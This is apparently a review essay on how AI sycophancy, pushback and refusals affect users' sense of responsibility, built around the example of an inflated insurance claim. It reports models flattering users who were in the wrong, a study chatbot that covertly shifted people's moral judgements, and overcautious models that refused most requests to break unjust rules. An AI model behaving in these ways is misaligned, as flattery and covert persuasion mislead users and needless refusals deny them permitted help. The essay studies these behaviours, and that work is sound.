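The researchers first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 48 percent more often than human advisers did. They sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also affirmed 47 percent of 6,560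 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

That last figure covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave about 1,430 of those, roughly a fifth of its replies. Many of the others were neutral or helped without comment. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

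### Three experiments on approval and disapproval

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's readers. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

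In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one over excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report instructing one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

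Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
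|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault in the letter after the assistant disapproved, compared with 50 percent after it approved. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but participants did not have to send it or face the other person.

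People rated the chatbot that agreed with them 6 to 9 percent higher on trust and 13 percent higher on how likely they were to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep their models agreeable.

Cheng and colleagues describe their results as a drop in people's willingness to take responsibility, but they did not ask participants how responsible they felt. Someone who ended a friendship for good reasons may feel entirely responsible for ending it and also entirely in the right. The conflicts were also over, so participants were judging something they had already done, whereas the user with the stolen laptop is deciding whether to go ahead with something that would make them money.

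In the live chat, people's ratings of how right they had been were 1.04 points, or about 25 percent, higher after approval than after disapproval. That implies averages of roughly 5.2 and 4.2, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. So after eight rounds with a chatbot that treated their conduct as morally unacceptable, people on average still thought they had been about as much in the right as in the wrong.

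The disapproving chatbot condemned every participant, some of whom may have been in the right. No outsider had judged these real conflicts the way the forum's readers had judged the imagined ones. If a participant had behaved reasonably and came away wanting to apologise, the chatbot had made them feel at fault when they were not.

### Whether flattery or pushback makes the difference

Without a neutral chatbot, these experiments can't show whether flattery or disapproval produced the gap. If people who discussed their conflict with a neutral chatbot had averaged 4.2, flattery would explain the whole difference, and if they had averaged 5.2, disapproval would. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

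Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a model rewrite its own replies to remove any affirming language. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. The topics were personal dilemmas in which the user was considering something questionable or had already done it, such as refusing to help someone.

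People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one.

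Both results suggest that challenging users affects them more than flattering them does. That would make sense if most people already think they are right, since they would learn nothing new from approval. It would also mean that pushback adds self-doubt rather than restoring anything the assistant had taken away.

But this evidence is indirect, because certainty is different from felt responsibility. A difference may also exist even if it was not statistically significant. If people take a neutral reply as approval, the neutral chatbot's replies may also have worked as mild flattery. The researchers did not compare all three chatbots on the ratings that Cheng and colleagues used.

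Disapproval may not be the cause of the effect either. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that the affirming chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 percent of its replies, while the disapproving one did so much more often. Participants may have become more willing to apologise because they thought about the other person, regardless of whether the chatbot disapproved. An assistant could encourage users to consider other people without passing judgement. For example, it could mention that inflated insurance claims raise other customers' premiums and then ask what the user wants to do.

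### Warnings about the assistant

If flattery does lower people's willingness to admit fault, a warning might protect them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with the affirming chatbot. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout:

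- One banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI.
- Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The last also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it, although the effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). Neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The plain statement that the chatbot was an AI changed none of these measures.

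The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they would care about. For feeling in the right, the confidence intervals for the two stronger warnings extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings could have had a small benefit, but not a large one. A rough calculation from the live chat in the earlier experiments puts the gap between approval and disapproval at about 0.6 standard deviations, so the warnings could have closed at most about a third of it.

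The banner described the chatbot without addressing the user's own conduct. A user can accept that chatbots flatter people and still think that this particular reply was fair. Pushback has to address the user's conduct, so the failure of these warnings isn't evidence against pushback. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants might instead ask questions that help users reason through a situation before offering any opinion, but they did not test this.

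### How a question could restore moral cost

Asking questions might discourage dishonesty when a request is self-serving. In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were much less honest when they delegated by setting a goal on a dial than when they had to write explicit rules. If that is because spelling out a lie is uncomfortable, an assistant could create the same discomfort by asking for the missing details.

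In the laptop example, the user writes, "Make the claim as strong as you can," and the assistant asks, "What did you pay for it?" The user can answer "$900" and will probably get an honest claim. They can answer "$900, but put $1,400", which states the fraud outright. Or they can answer "$1,400", which is a lie to the assistant as well as to the insurer. After the question, the user can inflate the claim only by explicitly lying or telling the assistant to lie, so doing it should feel more wrong.

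This is an inference, because no program in those experiments asked anyone a question. The researchers assigned each person to the dial or the rules before that person gave any instructions, whereas an assistant asks its question after the user has made a vague request. By then, some users may feel committed to the larger claim. The gap between the dial and the rules may also have had other causes, such as the dial's polite wording. Even if questions made users more honest, users might not feel more responsible.

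A question might even help a determined user. If the user falsely answers that the laptop cost $1,400, the assistant has no reason to object and writes a good claim. The user has told one more lie, but may find the second lie easier after telling the first.

### Questions that imply agreement

Some questions seem to have the opposite effect. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, asked 60 people to imagine a robot in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. One group imagined telling it to destroy "the computer", and the robot asked whether it should destroy the left one or the right one. The other group imagined the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Before and after the imagined exchange, participants rated how morally permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers. Ratings rose more in the group that had imagined the order to destroy.

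In a follow-up, *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos of a real robot. A man or woman in the video asked it to knock over a computer or to inspect one, and the robot again asked which computer. Beforehand, participants thought knocking one over would be wrong, rating its acceptability around 2 out of 7 on average. After the video, that rating rose by about one standard deviation more among those who saw the request to knock one over than among those who saw the request to inspect one. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 1.6, but even the low end is a moderate effect.

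Jackson and Williams's explanation is that asking "which one?" implies a willingness to comply. The robots they had in mind ask such questions automatically, before checking whether the request is acceptable. A robot might therefore ask which computer to destroy even if it would later refuse to destroy either. People who treat the robot as a member of the group, with some sense of the group's rules, may take the question as a sign that the rule against destroying them is weaker than they thought.

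The experiments can't establish that the robot's question changed people's minds. The researchers point out that the command itself may have done so, since someone who works in a laboratory may have a good reason to ask for a computer to be knocked over. A better comparison would have had the robot receive the same command and stay silent. Participants also rated what the robot was permitted to do, not how responsible the person giving the order would be, and those who watched the videos had given no order themselves.

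The difference between the two kinds of question still matters for the laptop claim. If the user asks for an inflated valuation and the assistant replies, "Should I put $1,400 or $1,500?", it treats the lie as settled and asks only about its size. Even an innocent question such as "Would you like a formal tone?" could suggest that nothing is wrong. "What did you pay for it?" doesn't suggest this, because the answer might be a reason to write a different claim.

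Jackson and Williams proposed testing a question that draws attention to the rule, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" The equivalent here would be, "You paid $900. Do you want me to write $1,400?" This seems the most promising form of pushback for making users feel responsible for the decision, because the assistant states the problem and asks them to decide. But if the user says yes and the assistant writes the claim, the user can reason that the assistant knew the facts and saw no serious problem. The user may then feel more comfortable than if the assistant had never asked.

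### Whether the assistant counts as a moral audience

People often behave better when someone might think badly of them. An assistant's objection may influence users less if they don't believe it can think badly of anyone. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) studied this in customer service and included a small pilot similar to the laptop example. Ninety-four people in Britain read about Sam, who had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 without proof. They predicted that Sam would ask for £726 on average if a human employee handled the claim and £807 if an AI did.

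In the main experiments, participants imagined that an online shop had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop. In the first, with 128 people, they were more inclined to keep the money if a chatbot had made the mistake (5.41 out of 7) than if an employee had (4.74). They also felt less judged by the chatbot, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect.

A later experiment with 196 people tested whether a writing task could restore the feeling of being judged. Half of the participants first wrote about a time when they had worried about someone's opinion of them, but this made no difference. Those who dealt with the chatbot rated how judged they felt at 1.41 out of 7 after the writing task and 1.65 without it, compared with 3.07 and 3.16 for those who dealt with Alex. Espartel and colleagues conclude that feeling judged depends on whether people think the agent can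 judge them, and that reminders can't create the feeling.

The difference in feeling judged is large, but its effect on honesty is less certain. Across the pilot and three experiments, the p-values for dishonest intentions ran from 0.034 to 0.070, so each result is close to the usual threshold. When participants in the last experiment had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, the type of agent made no significant difference. The scenarios also differed in more than the type of agent. Alex had apologised and answered personally, and might get into trouble over the lost £200. Some people may have wanted to protect Alex without caring what Alex thought of them.

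More importantly for pushback, neither Alex nor the chatbot voiced any disapproval. A chatbot that objects to a false claim at least appears to apply moral standards, while one that processes a discount gives no sign of having any. Espartel and colleagues expect the gap to narrow when a chatbot shows signs that it can evaluate people, but they did not test this.

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that disapproval can affect people even when they don't think it comes from a human. In their second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI rather than a person had written it, but its effect on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends was about the same. The argument itself may have persuaded them, whether or not they cared what its author thought of them.

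An assistant has more room to change a user's mind about an ambiguous quarrel than about an insurance claim the user already knows is false. An objection to the claim probably has to work by making the user uncomfortable, and a machine seems less able to do that than a person.

People may also object to an AI judging them. In one experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that participants considered AI more acceptable for checking whether others had followed moral rules than for making moral decisions (average ratings of 46.9 and 34.5). One reason they gave was that an AI has no ulterior motives. This suggests that users might accept "The policy covers what you paid" more readily than "That would be dishonest". However, participants were giving opinions about AI in general, not responding to an AI that had checked their own conduct.

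Reactions varied widely in the interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of how people respond when an AI disagrees with their moral judgements. One participant agreed that the AI knew more about moral questions than they did. Another thought AI was not yet developed enough to be trusted with such questions, and a third reread the question and decided that their own answer was more moral. An assistant's objection may therefore influence some users a lot and others hardly at all.

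### Adopting the assistant's verdict

Users who change their minds because the assistant disapproves may have replaced their own judgement with the assistant's. They would behave better, but they might not feel that the decision was theirs.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations included a severe case of a user handing over their moral judgement. At the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 conversations daily. Milder problems were more common in some areas. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had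 at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion.

In the conversations involving moral judgement, users typically asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. Claude sometimes labelled a partner "toxic" or divided blame in percentages. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower the user even when the aim is to help. On this view, a disapproving assistant is no safer than a flattering one if the user accepts whatever it decides.

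The study gives limited support to this worry because it mostly measured the potential for harm. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own, but they could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. They also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which may have removed requests like the inflated claim. Many of the verdicts they describe sided with the user against someone else, which makes those verdicts better evidence about sycophancy than about pushback.

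In 0.018 percent of conversations, users had acted on the assistant's guidance and apparently regretted it. Many had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Their comments included "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". These users disowned responsibility for what they had done because the assistant had supplied the words. However, they had a bad outcome to explain away, and someone who sends an honest claim on the assistant's advice has less reason to blame it.

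Changes in moral judgement may also outlast the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a 9-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

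Forty-seven people returned for a follow-up about two weeks later. For the acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating had fallen from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people who had also given low ratings that the chatbot could try to raise, the average for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

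The design makes the size of these changes hard to judge. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. Ratings of the comparison acts started near the middle, at about 5.6, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The participants were also judging strangers and had nothing to gain from a lenient view. Their opinions about how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

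The experiment by Teng and colleagues complicates the usual reply to the worry about borrowed verdicts, which is that an assistant can ask questions and leave the conclusion to the user. They had instructed their chatbot to steer people through questions and to avoid judging them. But a question can imply a verdict, as in "Don't you think other customers would mind paying for this?" If the user gives the expected answer, the conclusion is still largely the assistant's.

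The question "What did you pay for it?" is different because only the user knows the answer, and because it doesn't require the user to accept a new moral view. Most people already think a false insurance claim is wrong, so a user who backs down after the question is applying their own standard. The objection is stronger when the right answer is open to dispute, as when someone asks whether they owe a relative an apology. To leave that decision with the user, the assistant would have to ask what the relative might say, and then accept an answer it disagrees with.

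## When the assistant refuses

A refusal to write the $1,400 claim can affect the user in several ways at once, and these may push felt responsibility in different directions:

| What the refusal does | What changes for the user | Likely effect on felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Signals a norm | The user learns that the assistant treats the claim as wrong | Higher, if the user goes ahead anyway |
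| Adds effort | Making the false claim takes longer | Unclear, since the effort may only annoy the user |
| Withdraws the intermediary | The user has to write the false figure personally | Higher, because the assistant no longer has a part in the act |
| Removes the option | The user can't make the false claim at all | Lower, because the user has nothing left to decide |

Chatbots rarely remove the option of inflating an insurance claim, because the user can nearly always type the number somewhere else. An insurer's own online form could remove it by rejecting any value above the one on the receipt.

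Researchers could separate some of these effects by comparing a refusal with a technical fault. If the assistant crashed when the user asked for the false claim, the user would lose the same help and face the same extra work, but would get no hint that the request was wrong. If people felt just as responsible for a claim they wrote after a crash as for one they wrote after a refusal, the refusal's moral message would not be adding to their sense of responsibility.

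### The argument that refusals restore responsibility

The case for refusals can be set out in four steps:

1. People are most honest when they act for themselves. In the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues, about 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who wrote rules for a program.
2. They are more honest because a lie feels more like their own when they tell it in person. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Zoe Rahwan describes AI as creating "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".
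3. A refusal closes this distance by returning the act to the user.
4. The user will then either drop the lie or tell it knowing that it is theirs.

The evidence for the first step is good, but the 95 percent honesty figure covers everyone told to report their own rolls, including many people who would never ask for help with cheating. An assistant refuses only people who ask. Suppose 5 out of 100 people lie when they report for themselves, and 25 out of 100 similar people cheat when they write rules for the program. If everyone who would lie in person would also cheat through the program, then 5 of those 25 would still lie after a refusal and the other 20 would report honestly. The honesty rate among the people refused would be 80 percent instead of 95.

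That would still be a large benefit, but real users are probably harder to dissuade. Everyone in the rule-writing group had to use the program, whereas people who ask an assistant for a false insurance claim have sought help. They also stand to gain $500, while the participants could gain only cents. If 15 of every 25 people who were refused would write the false claim by hand, only 40 percent would be honest.

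Asking an assistant to lie may also change how a person feels about the lie. The people who reported their own rolls had not first tried to get a machine to lie for them. A user who has typed "make it $1,400" has already stated the false figure once and may find it easy to type again.

The second step has less support. Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern in participants' ratings of guilt and responsibility, so they can't conclude that feeling more responsible made people more honest. If users resemble the commanders in the shock experiments by Caspar and colleagues, they may also have lost little sense of responsibility, which would leave little for a refusal to restore.

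As for the third step, a refusal may return only a small part of the act to the user. If the assistant declines to write the false figure but writes an honest claim for $900, the user can change the number. The user then does the dishonest part by hand, but the assistant has done nearly all the writing. A user who takes the request to another assistant doesn't even have to change the number. An experiment could easily test whether people feel as responsible for changing one number as for writing the whole claim.

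The fourth step leaves out other ways people might respond. A user could send the false claim and feel entitled to the money, perhaps because the premiums are high or because the chatbot was rude. Another user could drop the claim only because writing it was too much trouble.

### The argument that refusals reduce responsibility

Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood enough about what they were doing. On this view, taking away people's options reduces both the blame and the credit they deserve. For example, if the insurer's form accepts only the $900 on the receipt, a user who submits an honest claim has not chosen to be honest.

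*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects how responsible they feel. The 274 participants watched ten short videos in which a delivery drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

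In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

The effect of having no choice was large. The researchers report a test statistic of H = 98.87, from which one can estimate how much of the variation in the ranking of participants' answers comes from the number of available actions:

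98.87 / (274 − 1) ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent

By the same calculation, the number of actions explains only about 4 percent of the variation in how responsible participants held the AI. Faas and colleagues state in their abstract that these ratings did not change, but they report a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Either way, participants who felt less responsible do not seem to have shifted much of the responsibility to the AI. Milgram's obedient participants likewise took less responsibility than defiant ones but did not assign more to the experimenter.

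No participant could have prevented the last crash. So people with two or more actions felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice, even though they had no more control over the outcome. Participants could also reject every action, but this could not save the drone, and they did it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it isn't enough to make an overseer responsible.

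An ordinary refusal leaves the user with more choice than that. The user with the stolen laptop can still send an honest claim, write a false one or try another tool. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so such a refusal probably doesn't make users feel much less responsible. But the experiment gives no reason to think a refusal makes them feel more responsible either, because that didn't happen when the AI removed some of the participants' options. With only about 70 people in each group, the researchers could have missed small differences in either direction.

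The situations also differ in what the machine leaves people to do. Participants who had only one available action carried out the AI's choice and then saw it fail. This is closer to an insurance form that fills in the laptop's value automatically than to a chatbot that declines to write a number. The participants also wanted to avoid the crash and could not profit from it, whereas the user wants the $500.

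### What people do after a refusal

No published study seems to have measured how guilty or responsible people felt after an AI system refused a self-serving request, how much they felt they owned what they did next, or whether they later became more honest. Researchers could measure these feelings with existing scales, such as the questions about guilt and shared responsibility from the advice experiment by Leib and colleagues.

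The closest evidence on behaviour comes from robots. Briggs, Williams and colleagues review experiments in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* in which participants had to tell a small humanlike robot to knock over towers of coloured cans. The participants arrived as the robot was finishing the red tower. It knocked over the other towers when told to, but protested when a participant chose the red one. If the participant insisted, it protested again and eventually acted distressed. It obeyed after three repeated requests.

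If other towers were still standing when the robot protested, nearly all participants sent it to a different one. Most participants who came back to the red tower again ordered the robot to knock it down, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The researchers found this effect with different robots and with both spoken and written protests.

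A machine that objects can therefore stop some people, at least for a while. But these participants were carrying out a task researchers had given them and had nothing to gain from destroying the red tower. They may have stopped because they felt sorry for a robot that seemed upset about losing its work. The robot also gave in eventually, so the experiments tested persistent pushback more than refusal. A chatbot that calmly declines to write a false claim gives the user much less reason for sympathy, and the user stands to lose $500 by stopping.

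### How people react to different kinds of refusal

Most research on refusals by chatbots measures what people think of the chatbot. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate 3,840 replies from chatbots. The researchers gave participants a motive for each request. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a light-hearted book or planning to turn them into something offensive. The chatbot then replied in one of five ways:

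- a direct refusal with no explanation
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- partial compliance, meaning a general and deliberately vague answer that never mentions refusing
- full compliance

People liked full compliance best, even when they had been assigned a malicious motive. Direct refusals got the lowest ratings on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. Refusals with an explanation fell between the two and were rated relatively high on transparency.

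In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants reacted more negatively to refusals when playing someone with malicious motives than when playing someone with harmless ones. If a refusal made people notice that they were doing something wrong, we might expect those with malicious motives to accept it as fair. The result is weak evidence against the idea that refusals prompt remorse, because the researchers could not check that participants stayed in their roles.

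The researchers also found that the chatbot's reply affected what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after they accounted for the motive behind the request. A refusal may therefore signal a norm to some degree. But participants were judging how the chatbot ought to behave, and a person who agrees that a chatbot should not write false claims may not feel any worse about writing one themselves.

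Partial compliance seems a poor way to make users feel responsible, however much they like it. If a user asks for a $1,400 claim for stolen electronics, the assistant might give general advice on describing the items and leave out the figure. The user would then have to add the dishonest figure themselves, without the assistant as an intermediary. But the assistant would not have told them that the figure is a problem, and they may never realise that it declined anything.

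### What reason the assistant gives

The reason an assistant gives for refusing may affect whom the user holds responsible for the refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, distinguish refusals that give no reason from those that appeal to inability, policy or ethics. In the laptop example, the assistant might say that it can't write insurance claims, that its guidelines don't allow it to inflate values, or that the claim would be dishonest. Drawing on theories of how people explain themselves, Li and colleagues argue that appealing to inability puts responsibility for the refusal on the assistant, appealing to policy puts it on an outside authority, and appealing to ethics puts it on the person who made the request.

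The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude. The models complied fully or partly with 21 percent of them. When they declined, most models usually gave ethical reasons. If Li and colleagues are right about how reasons work, these refusals are the most likely to direct users' attention to their own conduct. But the researchers examined only the models' replies, and users may feel accused without feeling responsible. Citing policy could also have a drawback, since it suggests that a tool with different rules would help.

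People who watch a refusal from the outside generally want it to include a moral reason. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 people videos in which someone told a robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The robot had both a moral reason to refuse and a practical one, because it was bad at handling cups. Each participant saw three requests and chose the best of four refusals to each:

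| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral and practical reasons | 126 |
| Practical reason only | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

Participants chose a refusal with a moral reason 258 of 291 times (89 percent). They disagreed about whether to add the practical reason. Some thought it would stop the person from asking again, while others thought the robot's throwing ability should not affect the decision.

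Harsher wording doesn't seem to make a request look worse. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students the board game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot for a hint or asked it to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either questioned whether the student should be asking this or said outright that it was wrong. Participants' ratings of how wrong the request was depended on what the student asked for, not on how the robot refused. But they found the robot too harsh and less likeable when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint.

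The blunter of the two refusals had no detectable extra effect on moral judgement, so a designer who hopes to make users see a false claim as more serious has little to gain from scolding them. The comparison can't show whether refusing has any effect at all, because both refusals suggested that the request was wrong.

Observers tend to think that direct refusals work better than indirect ones. In Mott, Smith and colleagues' *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, 200 people watched someone ask a robot to do things such as tamper with a colleague's payment or help with cheating. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely each style of refusal was to deal with the problem. Blunt refusals averaged 5.17 and formal, polite ones 5.13, compared with 4.63 for a chummy style and 4.05 for vague hints. They also found the formal, polite refusals the most appropriate.

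People who are refused may react differently from observers. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined telling a chatbot about a plan, such as eating fast food or watering the garden with a hose, and the chatbot then corrected them. Blunt corrections made participants feel that the chatbot was threatening their freedom, and left them less inclined to change their plans than polite suggestions did. These were corrections rather than refusals, and mostly concerned harmless habits, but the results are still a reason to doubt observers' predictions about what will work. Formal, polite refusals may be the safest choice, since observers thought them about as effective as blunt ones.

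### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to keep refusals short and avoid preaching. The models may push back politely when a request seems unwise, but should respect the user's final decision. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to raise concerns while respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and warns against moralising when nobody has asked.

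Neither company extends that respect to choices that harm others. A user who wants to take up a dangerous sport should get a warning at most, but one who wants to deceive an insurer should get a refusal. OpenAI justifies refusals mainly through a ranked set of rules, with its own at the top, while Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious objector. In Li and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's approach is closer to a refusal based on policy and Anthropic's to one based on ethics.

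Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about declining, and not to present a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort. This counts against the kind of partial compliance that participants liked in the study by Zheng and colleagues. However, Claude does not always have to give its reasons. An assistant that followed either document could therefore decline the $1,400 claim in one neutral sentence, which would spare the user a lecture but leave them to work out what was wrong with the request. These documents describe what the companies want, but Li and colleagues found ethical reasons in most models' refusals, which suggests that models often say more than they need to.

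### Mistaken refusals

A refusal can signal that a request is wrong only if users think the assistant can tell right from wrong. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that people should follow from rules that they may reasonably break. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair. Others were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose them, were applied unfairly, or allowed for a justified exception. One request came from a journalist censored by an authoritarian government. A request about insurance might involve an insurer that changed its policy to exclude laptops after a customer's laptop was stolen, and would not hear an appeal.

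The researchers collected replies from 18 model versions, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Another model then judged whether each reply practically helped the user get around the rule. The models declined 75.4 percent of the requests where the user had a good reason to break the rule. That figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested other routes, so some users would still have received useful advice.

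Some requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous if other people had it, such as how to get past a security system. When the researchers left these out, the models still declined 59.6 percent of the rest. According to the AI judge, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in more than half of their replies to requests with a good reason behind them. Human reviewers found the judge too generous on this point, but many models evidently considered the user's reasons and declined anyway.

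These figures make it possible to estimate how much a user can learn from a refusal. The models helped with only 4.2 percent of requests to break fair rules, so they declined 95.8 percent of those. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rule is fair. After a refusal, the chance should rise only slightly:

0.958 / (0.958 + 0.754) ≈ 0.56

If the assistant helps, the chance falls much further, to about 15 percent:

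0.042 / (0.042 + 0.246) ≈ 0.15

Given these numbers, a user would be right to pay little attention to a refusal and could reasonably treat help as a sign that the rule is bad. A model that refuses less often is not necessarily a better guide. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the requests with a good reason behind them, but also with 33.5 percent of the requests to break fair rules. A refusal from Grok would raise the chance that the rule is fair to about 61 percent, but its help would be weaker evidence that the rule is bad than help from a typical model.

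The calculation applies only to cases like those in the study. Pattison and colleagues kept cases in which the injustice was obvious, and users' everyday requests are probably a very different mix. Users also don't know these rates, and newer models may behave differently. The user with the stolen laptop already knows that lying to an insurer is wrong, so a refusal could still remind them of that even if it carried little information.

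No study has tested whether mistaken refusals lead people to ignore justified ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from refusals unrelated to ethics. Each of the 599 participants rated 18 replies from an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. Some refusals came with an explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information. Explanations made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. People may therefore stop giving an assistant credit for its reasons once it has refused them often enough.

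Nahar and colleagues also found that participants did not consider the system's answers more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. This bears on the worry that users may take an assistant's compliance as approval of what they are doing, though people might reason differently about approval than about accuracy.

If users do learn to discount refusals, a refusal would be just as inconvenient, but its moral message would be weaker. A user who has seen an assistant decline several harmless requests could blame its refusal of the $1,400 claim on oversensitive software. They would still have to type the false figure themselves, which might make them feel responsible, but they would have an easy excuse not to consider whether the assistant was right.

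## When users turn to a more compliant tool

A user whose assistant declines to write the $1,400 claim can paste the same request into another within a minute. If the second assistant complies, the insurer still loses $500, and any extra responsibility the user felt after the refusal may not last. Hardly any research follows users from one assistant to the next, but economists have studied what people do when they can choose who acts for them.

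### How people choose human agents

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, report three laboratory experiments on sharing money. Some participants repeatedly decided how much to give a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

Principals could have kept all the money by deciding for themselves, so they didn't need an agent to make more. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people may delegate partly to avoid taking direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. A principal who hires an agent can end up with nearly all the money without choosing to give the recipient nothing.

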